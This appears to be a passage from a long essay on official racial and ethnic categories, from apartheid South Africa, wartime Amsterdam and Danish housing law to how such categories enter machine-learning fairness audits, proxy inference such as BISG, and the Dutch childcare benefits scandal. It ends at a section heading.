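South Africa had racial laws long before 1950, but each had its own definitions. Posel's *What's in a name?* describes how a person could be "Coloured", the official term for people of mixed descent, when looking for work and "native" when contracting a customary marriage. A 1936 law even let well-educated Africans petition for promotion to Coloured. The Population Registration Act of 1950 was meant to give every citizen one race, which officials recorded in a central register and on an identity document. The Group Areas Act of the same year tied that race to where people could live, and further laws tied it to schooling and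 marriage. Some statutes kept their own definitions for several more years, which delayed the uniform system its designers intended.

The definitions were remarkably loose given how much depended on them. They appear in *Divide and Rule*, the South African History Archive's extract from the Act. A white person was someone who obviously looked white or whom others generally accepted as white. A native was a member of "any aboriginal race or tribe of Africa", either in fact or by general acceptance. A coloured person was anyone who was neither, and this residual category included about a million people.

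Some members of South Africa's parliament wanted race to be determined by descent. The government refused, and the interior minister argued that race was a matter of social standing, which public opinion could judge. Bowker and Star suggest that the government had a practical reason to refuse, since nearly all white South Africans had some traceable black African ancestry.

The state used a census to apply these definitions to millions of people. Many of the census-takers in 1951 were unemployed supporters of the governing party. In a single visit, they recorded a race for each person, and this record, which elsewhere would have been used only for statistics, typically became binding in every part of that person's life. Officials later sent teams to workplaces and stations to classify the rest.

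Each classifier had his own tests. Some pushed a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it would stay, and others felt earlobes. One official said he could tell a Coloured person "by the way he spits". In Johannesburg, according to a newspaper report, officials classified soccer players and owners of low beds as natives, and rugby players and owners of high beds as Coloureds. They classified one pair of twins as different races.

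Lawyers complained that the Act was vague. Posel argues that the vagueness made it more effective, because any white official could treat an ordinary prejudice as evidence and nearly anything a person did could count as a sign of race. Her argument is convincing, and it matters for judging later systems. The South African state had no reliable way to measure race, and its classifiers contradicted one another. These flaws did not weaken the classification, because schools, employers and the police had to act on the race recorded on a person's identity card.

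The government also changed the definition when it disliked the results. David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents, lived in a white part of Durban. His neighbours swore affidavits that they accepted him as white, and he received a white identity card. Parliament then amended the Act so that people who admitted to a particular descent were classified by it, even if others accepted them as white.

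Sandra Laing's life shows what Bowker and Star mean by torque. Her parents were officially white and had raised her as white, but her skin was brown. In 1966, when she was ten, officials reclassified her as Coloured and she had to leave her white boarding school. She could legally keep living with her family only if they registered her as a servant. Her father appealed for two years, while she put on her school uniform in the mornings and waited at home. Officials then reclassified her as white, but the other parents still did not want her in the school. As an adult she lived with a black man, and she applied to be reclassified again so that the couple could live together legally.

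In apartheid South Africa, people had thirty days to object to a racial classification, and an appeal took fourteen months on average. Many families kept their children out of Coloured schools while they waited, because a board could treat enrolment as proof that a child was Coloured. One girl in Cape Town studied by correspondence for eight years. About 100,000 people applied to change their race, and few succeeded. The boards seem to have been stricter than the law required, since judges upheld them in only one of the ten reported cases decided on the merits.

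| Change of classification, 1968 | People | Of these, at their own request |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured to White | 91 | 91 |
| Bantu (African) to Coloured | 136 | 136 |
| White to Coloured | 9 | 1 |
| Coloured to Bantu | 29 | 3 |

All 227 people who moved up the hierarchy had asked to, compared with 4 of the 38 who moved down. As in Punjab, people moved towards the class with privileges. Some people had the opposite incentive. One man of Coloured appearance asked to become African because he traded in an African area and wanted to keep his business.

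Posel argues that official racial classification also changed how people thought, and she uses Hacking's term for this. People who appealed their classification often relied on the same signs as the classifiers. Martha Goliath, a witness in one case, said her family ate meat, rice and vegetables at midday, "unlike natives". Because the law kept people apart, they also had less chance to learn how alike they were.

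The class could change in ways the government had not planned. In the 1950s, people who disapproved of passing as white mostly objected that it split families. By 1975, when the Black Consciousness movement was spreading, most Coloured people in one survey disapproved, mainly out of loyalty to the Coloured group.

It is uncertain how much of this the Act itself caused. In a post-apartheid survey, 52.7 percent of Africans and 18.5 percent of whites found it hard to imagine ever being friends with people of another race. But there are no comparable earlier figures, and segregation and white supremacy were older than the Act. Posel also thinks the Act had much less effect on the thinking of affluent and politically active people. There is overwhelming evidence that official race controlled people's lives, but the claim that it changed how they thought rests mostly on a plausible reading of court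 transcripts and newspapers.

### The Amsterdam register

South African officials enforced a category they could barely define, whereas Dutch officials under German occupation had exceptionally good records. They used these to make the 1941 dot map of Amsterdam's Jewish residents. Scott wrote that such legibility "merely amplified the capacity of the state for discriminating interventions". If he was right, occupied countries with better records should have lost more of their Jewish population than others facing the same murderous purpose.

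The Netherlands seems at first to fit this pattern. Of the roughly 140,000 people there whom the Nazis considered fully Jewish in 1941, 27 percent survived, compared with 60 percent in Belgium and 75 percent in France (Croes 2006, *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*). The historian J. C. H. Blom considered the almost complete Dutch population register and the hard-to-forge identity cards among the most important reasons for the low Dutch rate. Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German website on teaching history, takes a similar view, stressing that any policeman could recognise a Jewish person by the "J" stamped on the card and that registration in Belgium was far less systematic.

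In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who headed the occupation government, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register by late February. Hardly anyone refused, and 160,820 people registered. Clerks copied the forms onto cards, and one set of cards went to the German office that chose people for deportation. The copying took months even with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, and the German security police did not want to wait, so they told towns to send their own lists.

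Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (the importance of registering Jews for their destruction), tested whether registration affected the share of Jews who died. He compared 21 countries or areas that the Nazis occupied or that collaborated with them, and then compared Dutch municipalities. Registration by itself had no significant effect in either comparison.

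His cases help to explain why. Belgian municipalities also kept a register of Jews, and Antwerp temporarily hired forty extra staff for it. In Brussels 37 percent of the Jewish population died, compared with 65 percent in Antwerp, where the police helped more readily with the round-ups. Antwerp had also started registering foreign Jews earlier, so records may still explain part of the gap. Elsewhere the Germans found Jews without good lists. In the Italian zone of France, the SS seized men in the street and deported those who were circumcised. In Athens, where the Italians had destroyed the lists and the rabbi refused to supply new ones, a German general ordered Jews to register at the synagogue.

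Croes found large differences within the Netherlands as well. The survival rate was 20 percent in the province of Drenthe and 51 percent in Utrecht, although the same registration order applied in both. It was 25 percent in Amsterdam and 52 percent in Enschede. Croes thinks historians should pay more attention to how successfully the security police in each district hunted down people in hiding.

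None of this refutes Blom. Nearly every Jewish person in the Netherlands registered, so a comparison of Dutch towns cannot show what would have happened without a register. With only twenty-one areas, which varied in many other ways, a statistical test could also easily miss a real effect. The differences do rule out the stronger view that a good register settled people's fate. It probably saved the police time and made hiding harder, but the number of deaths also depended heavily on who was searching and who was willing to offer shelter.

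### Denmark's "non-Western" residents

A statistics office does not control how others use its categories. Statistics Denmark divides immigrants and their descendants into Western and non-Western. Western countries are those of the European Union and a short list of others, including Norway, Britain, the United States and Australia, and all other countries are non-Western. A child born in Denmark to two immigrants from Turkey is a non-Western descendant. That label does not affect where the child can live if it is used only in a table of employment rates.

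*Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin* (de Vries, 2025) sets out the three tiers into which Danish housing law divides troubled public housing estates. A "vulnerable housing area" does badly on measures such as unemployment and crime. If more than half of its residents are non-Western, it is also a "parallel society", which officials used to call a ghetto. According to *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, an estate can become a "transformation area" when that share has been above half for five years. The housing association must then reduce the proportion of public family housing, for example by selling or demolishing flats, and it may end tenants' leases to do so.

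Two estates with the same unemployment and crime can therefore face different legal consequences because 49 percent of residents are non-Western in one and 51 percent in the other. Unlike in Punjab and South Africa, the consequence depends on the whole estate rather than one person's classification, so a tenant can lose her flat because of how officials classify her neighbours, whatever her own background.

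Tenants of two estates, Ringparken in Slagelse and Mjølnerparken in Copenhagen, challenged the loss of their leases and the plans that led to it. According to the European Database of Asylum Law's *Danish public housing legislation may constitute direct and indirect discrimination*, the High Court of Eastern Denmark combined five sets of proceedings into one request to the EU Court of Justice (case C-417/23). EU law forbids housing discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, and the Danish judges asked whether the term "ethnic origin" covers a group defined as "non-Western".

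A class can be ethnic because of how officials separate it from everyone else, even when its members have little in common. One argument against calling a class ethnic when it includes people from Japan, Somalia and Brazil is that they share no language, religion or history, and are grouped together only because their countries are missing from a list. But South Africa also defined Coloured people by the categories they did not fit, and that classification was still racial.

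In February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court, concluded that the law discriminates directly on an ethnic criterion. On December 18, 2025 the Court ruled that the law may discriminate on that basis, directly or indirectly, and left the decision to the Danish judges. They must decide whether the law puts people from certain ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage. If they find indirect discrimination, they must also decide whether the measures are appropriate, necessary and proportionate to the aim of social cohesion and integration.

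Legal scholars argued in early 2026 over how much the Court had left open. *When Context Disappears* (Atalay, 2026) criticised the ruling in early January. In March, EU Law Analysis (2026) called the Court's treatment of ethnic origin "a step forward but not quite there yet". Under the ruling, Danish officials cannot escape discrimination law simply by pointing out that their category came from a statistical table, but the ruling did not itself strike down the Danish law or give anyone back a lease.

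### Groups that ask for a category

Activists and businesses sometimes help governments establish categories. In *Making Hispanics* (2014), the sociologist G. Cristina Mora traces how "Hispanic" became an American category in the 1970s and 1980s. Mexican Americans in the Southwest, Puerto Ricans in New York and Cubans in Florida had mostly organised separately. Mexican American activists complained that the census grouped their communities with whites, which left them without figures to show federal agencies how poor those communities were. Census officials wanted the activists' help after complaints that the 1970 census had missed many people. Spanish-language broadcasters wanted a national audience to sell to advertisers. Mora argues that all three groups promoted the new category and kept its definition vague so that each could use it for its own purposes.

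In her account, the people who wanted the category helped to make it, because money and legal protection depended on numbers. This is good evidence against any theory in which officials classify and everyone else submits. Some castes in Punjab had likewise asked the government to put them on its list. But the activists were bargaining with agencies that already distributed help by group, and a community that those agencies could not count had little leverage.

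South Africa's post-apartheid Employment Equity Act gives preference in hiring to black people, women and people with disabilities. "Black" is meant to cover everyone whom the old government classified as African, Coloured or Indian. Posel sees no easy way to apply such a law. If people may choose their own race, those whom apartheid favoured can claim the benefit, but otherwise someone in authority must again decide who is Coloured, and on what evidence. For adults who were classified under apartheid, the old classification already settles the question.

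## How official categories enter machine learning

Analysts who build a predictive model usually start with records in which a clerk, a police officer or the person concerned has already chosen a category. They can feed that category to the model as a feature, as the Dutch tax authority did with nationality in a model of benefit claims. They can make it the label that the model learns to predict. Or they can keep it out of the model and use it as a group attribute, to check whether the model treats some groups worse than others. Researchers also call group attributes "protected classes" or "sensitive features", among other names (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022).

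### Race codes in American mortgage records

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, American lenders report home loan applications to the government. The published file contains official categories that can serve in all of these roles. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues used the 2021 file to compare five common kinds of lending model. Most of the researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation. The file's broad race codes match the five races in the 1997 version of Directive 15, with finer codes below them. An Asian applicant may have code 2, or a code from 21 to 27 for a more specific answer such as Chinese or Vietnamese. Ethnicity has its own column, in which 1 means Hispanic and 11 means Mexican.

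Before comparing groups, the researchers merged the codes as follows.

| Codes in the file | Class in the study |
|---|---|
| Any Hispanic ethnicity code, whatever the race | Hispanic |
| Asian, or any of the seven finer Asian codes | Asian |
| Black or African American | Black |
| White | White |
| American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | Other race |
| Information not provided | Race not reported |

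These rules classified a Black Puerto Rican applicant as Hispanic, and a Navajo and a Samoan applicant both as "other race". They also used only the first race each applicant gave. In the study's breakdown of the file, people of two or more races make up 0.03 percent of the records, compared with 10.2 percent of the population in the 2020 census. Differences between borrowers and the general population can hardly explain a gap of more than three hundredfold. Almost 24 percent of the records had no usable race data.

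The researchers trained each kind of model with and without race as a feature. The file also gives the minority share of the population in each applicant's neighbourhood, which can indicate race, so when they left race out they removed that figure too, along with sex. For three of the five models, adding race hardly changed how accurately they predicted lenders' decisions. It had more effect in a simulation of a single lender with a billion dollars to lend, where several of the models turned down a smaller share of Black applicants when race was an input. The simulated market is much simpler than a real one, but the result is a good reason not to assume that removing a category from a model helps the people in that category.

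HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* describes a study in which Madison Coots of Harvard and her colleagues compared predictions of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer made with and without race. Predictions made without race were substantially wrong for some racial and ethnic groups, but including it brought only a small overall medical benefit. One reason is that a better prediction changes the screening decision only for patients close to the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of screening nearly balance.

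If analysts remove race but keep a variable such as postcode, they have to decide whether that variable is a proxy for race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a California Law Review article, argues that this is a political question that statistical methods cannot settle, and that developers who decide it take over a role that used to belong to judges.

The label in the mortgage study comes from a column headed "action taken", in which lenders record whether they made the loan, denied the application or did something else. Samad and colleagues reduced these codes to "approved" and "denied". The public file does not show who later defaulted, so they assumed that borrowers repaid every approved loan and that every denied applicant would have defaulted. They state this openly and had few alternatives with these data, but the label treats a loan officer's decision as a fact about the applicant.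 If an officer wrongly turned down a reliable borrower in 2021, a model that approves her is scored as wrong. Accuracy in this study therefore measures how closely a model reproduces lenders' past decisions, and the most accurate model had a median accuracy of just over 67 percent.

### How researchers choose groups and outcomes

The best-known group attribute in fairness research is defendants' race, as recorded by a sheriff's office in Florida. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and reported that it gave Black and white defendants high scores at different rates. They took each defendant's race from the records of the Broward County sheriff. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) tried to find out how that information had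 got into the records.

The county's list of races resembled the census list, but it had no class for Pacific Islanders and it treated Hispanic as a race. Hanna and colleagues suspect that Directive 15 influenced it. When they asked Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, how the county decided who belonged in each class, he said he did not know. Defendants may have stated their own race, a clerk may have copied it from another record, or a deputy may have judged by looking. A sociologist who studies incarceration in Wisconsin told Hanna and colleagues that a person's race can change from record to record within a single jurisdiction.

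These methods measure different things. Hanna and colleagues distinguish the race people would name if nobody gave them a list from the race they tick on a form, the race others take them to be, and the race they believe others see. Skin colour and other physical features are different again. The race a police officer perceived matters for a study of racial profiling, while disease rates by race are usually based on what people ticked. If deputies in Broward County judged race by eye, their records may be a better guide to discrimination by officials than a self-completed form, but nobody can tell without knowing how the deputies recorded race.

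A group attribute may also change in response to the outcome under study. Hanna and colleagues cite survey research in which people who had been in prison or lost their jobs became more likely to identify as Black, and people whose position improved became more likely to identify as white. This is close to Hacking's looping effect. Researchers who compare how a court system treats Black and white people may therefore be using categories whose membership the court system has influenced.

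In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (2023), Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs looked for such choices in 60 papers that mention race, published between 2018 and 2020 at the main conference on algorithmic fairness. Twenty-four of the papers named specific racial categories, and together they used 14 different sets of categories. Eleven papers compared only Black and white people, and none used the exact categories of the American census.

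Only three of the 24 papers explained how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" category, another counted them under "other" and the third excluded them. One paper reported results under three sets of categories without explaining why. It also didn't specify whether "other" included Asian and Hispanic people when they had no category of their own.

Only 13 of the 60 papers gave a reason for their choice of categories. Some kept the categories already in their data. One team combined race and ethnicity because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had recorded them in one field. Others used exactly two groups because their algorithm could not handle more, or merged small groups to get more reliable statistics. One team had no data on any protected characteristic, so it substituted the first two-valued column in its file. That may be acceptable for testing whether an algorithm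 runs, but it cannot show how the algorithm would treat a racial group.

Abdu and colleagues conclude that the habits of computer science shape these categories as much as the law does. Their evidence is good for the papers they read, though only one author classified them, and they do not claim the results hold for the rest of the field. The problem seems to have outlasted the period they studied. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, still found little attention to how researchers justify their categories or decide who belongs in them.

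Researchers cannot avoid the problem by dropping race. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) argues that a system that ignores racial categories will reflect the inequality already in its data, while one that uses them relies on a classification that ranked people from the start. Hanna and colleagues agree that fairness research needs racial categories, and they ask researchers to explain which ones they use and how they measured them.

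Labels involve a similar choice, because what an organisation wants to predict is often missing from its files. A hospital may want to find the patients who most need care, or a school may want to know whether a student's writing is authentic. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they turn such ideas into something a model can predict, and watched them work on a hypothetical case.

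The data scientists in these interviews mostly started with the data they had, tried an outcome, and revised it if it did not work. Textbooks on measurement instead recommend defining the concept first and then collecting data to fit it. Guerdan and colleagues call the data scientists' approach bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things from whatever is at hand. The data scientists wanted a label that captured the concept but was also simple, portable, affordable and easy to predict. If a label failed one of these criteria, they might swap it for another or combine several outcomes into one. Some gave up on a project when nothing worked.

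The interviewees knew that their labels were imperfect, and some found solutions that a fixed plan would probably have missed. But their method favours whatever an institution already records consistently. A hospital records what each patient's care cost but not how much care they needed, so cost can become a substitute for need. The interviews show that a category can become a label because it was available and a model could predict it, even when nobody thought it the best measure, but fifteen interviews in two fields cannot show how often this happens.

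### What coarse categories hide

A broad category can make a model look fair when it is not. Suppose a class contains two subgroups of equal size, and a model makes errors for 5 percent of one and 25 percent of the other. The class as a whole has an error rate of 15 percent. An auditor who compares it with another class that has the same overall rate will find no gap.

The result also depends on the sizes of the subgroups. If only 200 people belong to the badly served subgroup and 1,800 to the other, the model makes 50 errors in the first and 90 in the second, so its error rate for the whole class is 7 percent. The model now seems to serve the class better than the comparison group, although its error rate is 25 percent for a tenth of the class.

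In the mortgage study, for example, Samad and colleagues compared the models' errors for white applicants with those for Black applicants, and then with those for people of colour as a single group. One of their measures was the false positive rate.

| Model | Gap between white and Black applicants (percentage points) | Gap between white applicants and people of colour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
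| Logistic regression | 10 | 0 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 4 | 1 |
| Decision tree | 17 | 9 |
| Naive Bayes | 5 | 0 |
| Random forest | 43 | 21 |

The gap was smaller for the merged group on all six fairness measures and for all five models. The figures for one measure, equal odds, do not match its stated formula, so the exact values deserve some caution. Even so, an auditor who tested the logistic regression model for people of colour as a single group would report equal false positive rates and miss a 10-point gap for Black applicants.

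The most detailed evidence comes from records of 418,000 visits to the emergency department of one Boston hospital, which Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*. Patients could give a broad race such as "Asian" or a more specific answer such as "Asian - Chinese", so the researchers could divide four broad classes into 26 smaller groups. Patients who had given only a broad race formed their own group within each class.

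The researchers tested two scores that doctors already use and three models they trained themselves. The models predicted whether the hospital would admit a patient, whether the patient would die or need intensive care, and whether the patient would return within 72 hours. For each outcome, the researchers measured performance in four ways, which gave twelve comparisons. In each one, they calculated how much the models' performance varied between the four broad classes and how much it varied, on average, between the smaller groups within a class. The variation within classes was larger in nine of the twelve, sometimes more than twice as large.

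This result could have arisen by chance, because small groups produce noisy estimates. The researchers checked by reducing the broad classes to about the size of the smaller groups, and the pattern remained. When predicting admission and when predicting death or intensive care, the models also did no worse for groups with fewer patients, so a shortage of training data does not explain most of the differences.

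Brazilian patients had some of the worst results. Following the hospital's coding and census guidelines, the study counted them as White, a class where they made up 820 of the 126,000 patients. The hospital admitted them less often than White patients as a whole, and the model missed more of those it did admit. In three of the four broad classes, the relationship between triage scores and death or intensive care also varied between the smaller groups. Triage nurses score each patient's condition from 1 to 5, and if they used the scale consistently, a given score should imply the same risk for everyone.

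All of the data came from one hospital, so they don't support conclusions about Brazilian or Korean patients elsewhere. The comparison also gives every group equal weight, whether it has 250 patients or 117,000, and more than nine in ten White patients gave no specific answer. The study is therefore stronger evidence about what an audit can miss than about how a typical patient fares. It is convincing about audits because most fairness audits in American medicine use only the broad classes.

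However, finer categories produce smaller groups, whose error rates are harder to measure accurately. If a group has 40 members and a true error rate of 25 percent, an auditor could easily measure anything from 12 to 38 percent. Some merging is unavoidable when groups are this small. An auditor who merges them should report that the test cannot detect differences within the merged class, instead of reporting that there are none.

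### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Mortgage lenders have to record race, but many other American institutions don't have this data, and some cannot legally collect it. Analysts may then use proxy inference, estimating a person's category from other data. The most widely used method for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study disparities in care. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used estimates of race to look for disparities in car loans, as Dong and Wang recount in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026).

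BISG combines two census tables. One gives the racial make-up of the people with each common surname, and the other shows where the members of each race live. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to race *r* is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / sum of the same product over all races.

Here P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to race *r*, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of members of race *r* who live in area *g*. The final division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

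Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and 60 percent of people with a certain surname belong to A. A person with that surname lives in an area where 0.01 percent of all members of A and 0.04 percent of all members of B live.

| Group | From the surname | From the area | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 27% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.0004 | 0.00016 | 73% |

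The surname alone suggested A, but adding the address makes B more likely, because members of B are four times as likely as members of A to live in that area.

The formula assumes that surname and location are independent among people of the same race, but often they are not. Families named Nguyen and families named Patel both count as Asian in the census tables, but they tend to live in different neighbourhoods. The calculation uses one geographical pattern for all Asian Americans, so it will misjudge some people in both groups. The method also depends on the categories of the census that supplied its tables. With tables from 2010, for example, it cannot estimate whether someone is Middle Eastern.

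LinkedIn uses BISG to audit the systems that rank people and job recommendations for its American members. Only about 6 percent have told the company their race, and they are not typical of the rest. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) explains how LinkedIn measures fairness without storing an estimated race for anyone. One team calculates the race probabilities and another holds the ranking results. They exchange encrypted data, so neither team sees a member's name, estimated race and results together. The system then deletes the individual records and keeps only averages for each group.

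To calculate those averages, LinkedIn counts every member partly in each group. The person in the example above would count as 0.27 of a member of A and 0.73 of a member of B. If *p* is a member's probability of belonging to a group and *f* is the result for that member, such as whether the system made an error, then

group average = sum of (*p* × *f*) / sum of *p*.

Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group avoids forcing uncertain cases into one class, but it can still make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have error rates of 5 and 25 percent, and the method gives everyone an 80 percent probability of belonging to their true group. The estimated rate for A is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25, or 9 percent, and the rate for B is 21 percent. The estimated gap is therefore 12 points, while the real gap is 20. If the method gave everyone a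 50 percent probability of belonging to each group, both estimated rates would be 15 percent and the gap would disappear, as it did when two subgroups shared one coarse class.

The method may also overstate the gap if members of B who live in mostly B areas fare worse than those who live elsewhere, because it gives them more weight. Osoba and colleagues warn mainly about understating the gap, since people whose names and addresses reveal little about their race pull every group's average towards the same value.

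They tested two ranking systems. In the one that ranks members, they found no sign that Black, Hispanic and Native American members, treated as one group, ranked lower than they should have. They merged these groups because the test compares neighbours in a ranked list, and six separate groups would have left too few examples of some pairs. In the one that recommends items to members, they kept all six racial groups and found no statistically significant difference in recommendation quality.

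These results are only partly reassuring. LinkedIn treats a difference as significant only if the groups' confidence intervals, the ranges that probably contain their true averages, do not all overlap. This test is lenient, because two groups can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The intervals also leave out any error in the estimates of race. Together with the shrinking effect and the merged groups, these limitations make the audits more likely to miss a real gap than to report a false one. The company also had to exclude residents of some states because of privacy laws there. In the recommendation audit, every group scored below 80 percent of the average for the system's full test data, which suggests that the people in the audit were unlike its users as a whole.

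LinkedIn checked its estimates against the stated race of members who had provided it. Adding first names made no meaningful difference. Leaving out location slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups. Upturn's *Imperfect Inferences* (2022) similarly compared inferred categories with the answers of Uber users who had agreed to share them for research. LinkedIn's engineers cite it as evidence that BISG's accuracy varies with age.

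Proxy inference allows audits that may not otherwise happen, and LinkedIn's design limits the estimates to statistical use. The formula itself does not prevent other uses. An advertiser could use the same probabilities to decide which individuals see a job advertisement. This would be an administrative use of a guess, and the people affected would have no record to correct.

### Gender and faces

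Researchers often estimate gender from first names or photographs in much the same way. Many transgender and nonbinary people object because this assigns a gender the person may reject and assumes that everyone is visibly either a man or a woman. But researchers also rely on such estimates to show that women face discrimination. Dong and Wang try to reconcile the two positions by separating whether a prediction is legitimate from whether it produces a valid measurement.

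They define a prediction as illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, which they think all gender prediction does to some degree. An illegitimate prediction should therefore have no authority over how anyone treats the person. A measurement is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. An employer who rejects women's applications may know only the applicants' names, so an estimate based on names can pick out roughly the people whom the employer took to be women, even if it is wrong about how some of them identify.

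Dong and Wang use the term imputation for predictions used only to describe or audit a system, with conclusions drawn about groups rather than individuals. They argue that imputation can produce valid measurements of discrimination against women, but is much less suited to measuring discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, whom the usual two categories leave out or misclassify. Because they think imputation can cause harm, they would allow it only where it helps to fight discrimination, no other reasonable method would work, and researchers minimize the harm.

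Their distinction works best when the person who discriminates and the software rely on the same evidence. It is less helpful when a name is a poor guide to what causes the disparity. A comparison of medical treatment, for example, may depend on the sex in a patient's file, the patient's body or how a doctor perceives the patient, and these can differ. The definition of imputation also leaves a practical difficulty, because a data file looks the same whether its owner plans to publish an average or act on each row.

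Software can also estimate race from faces. FairFace, a program trained on more than 100,000 photographs labeled by race, can sort faces into either four races or seven. Neither list matches the census. The longer one, for example, has separate Indian and Middle Eastern categories and includes "Latino Hispanic" as a race.

In *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025) used FairFace to study referees in American women's professional basketball. They counted a person as Black if the program chose "Black" from either its shorter or its longer list of racial categories, and as non-Black otherwise, so FairFace's labels became the group attribute in their study. For one referee, FairFace gave a 94 percent probability of White on the shorter list but chose Latino Hispanic on the longer one. This disagreement did not affect the referee's classification because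 both answers counted as non-Black.

The study found no racial bias in foul calls from 2004 to 2006. Between 2007 and 2010, after newspapers had reported bias among referees in the men's league, women players received fewer fouls when more of the referees were of a different race. The researchers interpret this pattern, which had faded by 2011 to 2014, as overcorrection. They also had human raters classify people by race and measured skin tone on a continuous scale, so they did not depend on FairFace alone.

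FairFace classifies race by appearance, as officials in apartheid South Africa often did, but here its output went only into a statistical table. Appearance is also a sensible measure here, because a referee who favours or penalises players by race can see what they look like. For a study of voting or political loyalty, Hanna and colleagues would prefer to ask people how they identify, which a photograph cannot show.

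## How a computer's classification becomes a penalty

LinkedIn deletes its estimates of members' race once it has averaged them, so nobody loses a job because of one. When a public agency acts on individual results, someone can lose a benefit or a vote because of a score or a failed database match. How much they lose depends on rules about evidence, deadlines and repayment. These rules are often older than the software, and officials could change them without altering it.

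### From a flag to a penalty

The imaginary town flagged 400 households for possible overpayments of housing benefit, 160 of them by mistake. Six things affect what happens to those 160:

1. the threshold for a flag, which in record matching is how poorly two records must match;
2. the rule that a flag triggers, such as a letter or a suspended payment;
3. the burden of proof, meaning whether the town must show that it overpaid or the household must show that it did not;
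4. the time the household has to respond;
5. the spread of the flag to other agencies;
6. the correction, meaning whether those agencies also learn that the flag was wrong.

The burden of proof matters most to people who do not reply. Suppose a quarter of the wrongly flagged households, 40 in all, miss a one-month deadline because they have moved or cannot find their old payslips. They all lose their benefit if they have to prove their case, but keep it if the town has to prove its own. Allowing a second month might halve the number who lose it.

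Mistakes last longer once agencies share them. If the town passes the 40 names to the tax office, later clears 30 of them and tells nobody, those 30 households remain suspects in the tax office's file, which the town does not control. They may never find out why the tax office is questioning them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates of their income and hours of care, and corrects the amount after the year ends. Many honest families therefore have to pay something back.

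In 2013 Dutch journalists reported that organised groups had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits at addresses where they did not live, and politicians demanded tighter checks. The tax authority's benefits office introduced a risk classification model the same year. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It scored new claims and changes to existing ones, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores.

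One of the model's features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that using this feature was unlawful and discriminatory, and that the office did not need it. Officials had some reason to look at residence status, since foreign nationals qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, but a yes-or-no entry for Dutch nationality does not show whether they do. The office stopped using the feature in October 2018. The regulator also found that the office had used nationality when it looked for organised fraud, and had kept records of second nationalities for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier. In 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

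Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* concluded that the model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, and called the practice racial profiling. The officials who reviewed a high-scoring claim did not learn what had raised the score, so they could not tell whether it reflected an irregularity or the applicant's nationality. Amnesty also warned that a model that learns from earlier checks can reinforce the suspicions that guided them. Because an official reviewed each claim, parents would have struggled to invoke the European limits on fully automated decisions.

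A review could cost a family a full year's benefit. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 in a year, the benefit covers €9,000, and the parents owe the other €1,000. When an official asks for proof, the parents can document only €9,800 in payments. A proportional reduction would cut their benefit by 2 percent, or €180. The benefits office instead held that parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost had no right to any benefit for that year, so it would demand the whole €9,000 back.

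The office maintained that the statute left it no choice, and for years the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed. In October 2019 the court abandoned this reading and allowed proportionate repayment, although parliament had not changed the statute. Officials and judges had therefore chosen the all-or-nothing rule at least as much as legislators had.

Other rules made the debts harder to pay off. The office could record that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, sometimes mainly because the debt was large. Parents with this label could not get a repayment plan based on what they could afford. A missing receipt could lead to a large debt, and the office could then treat the size of that debt as a sign of fraud.

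The tax authority also kept a separate list of fraud suspicions covering more than 270,000 people. Officials shared some entries with other government bodies. They did not tell people they were on the list, so those people could hardly ask for corrections. The authority shut the list down in 2020, and the data protection regulator fined it another €3.7 million in 2022.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the treatment of the parents an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers, the tax authority, the parliament that had passed such a strict law, and the judges who had upheld it. The government resigned the following month. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied for compensation, and officials had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims.

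### Which harms came from the model

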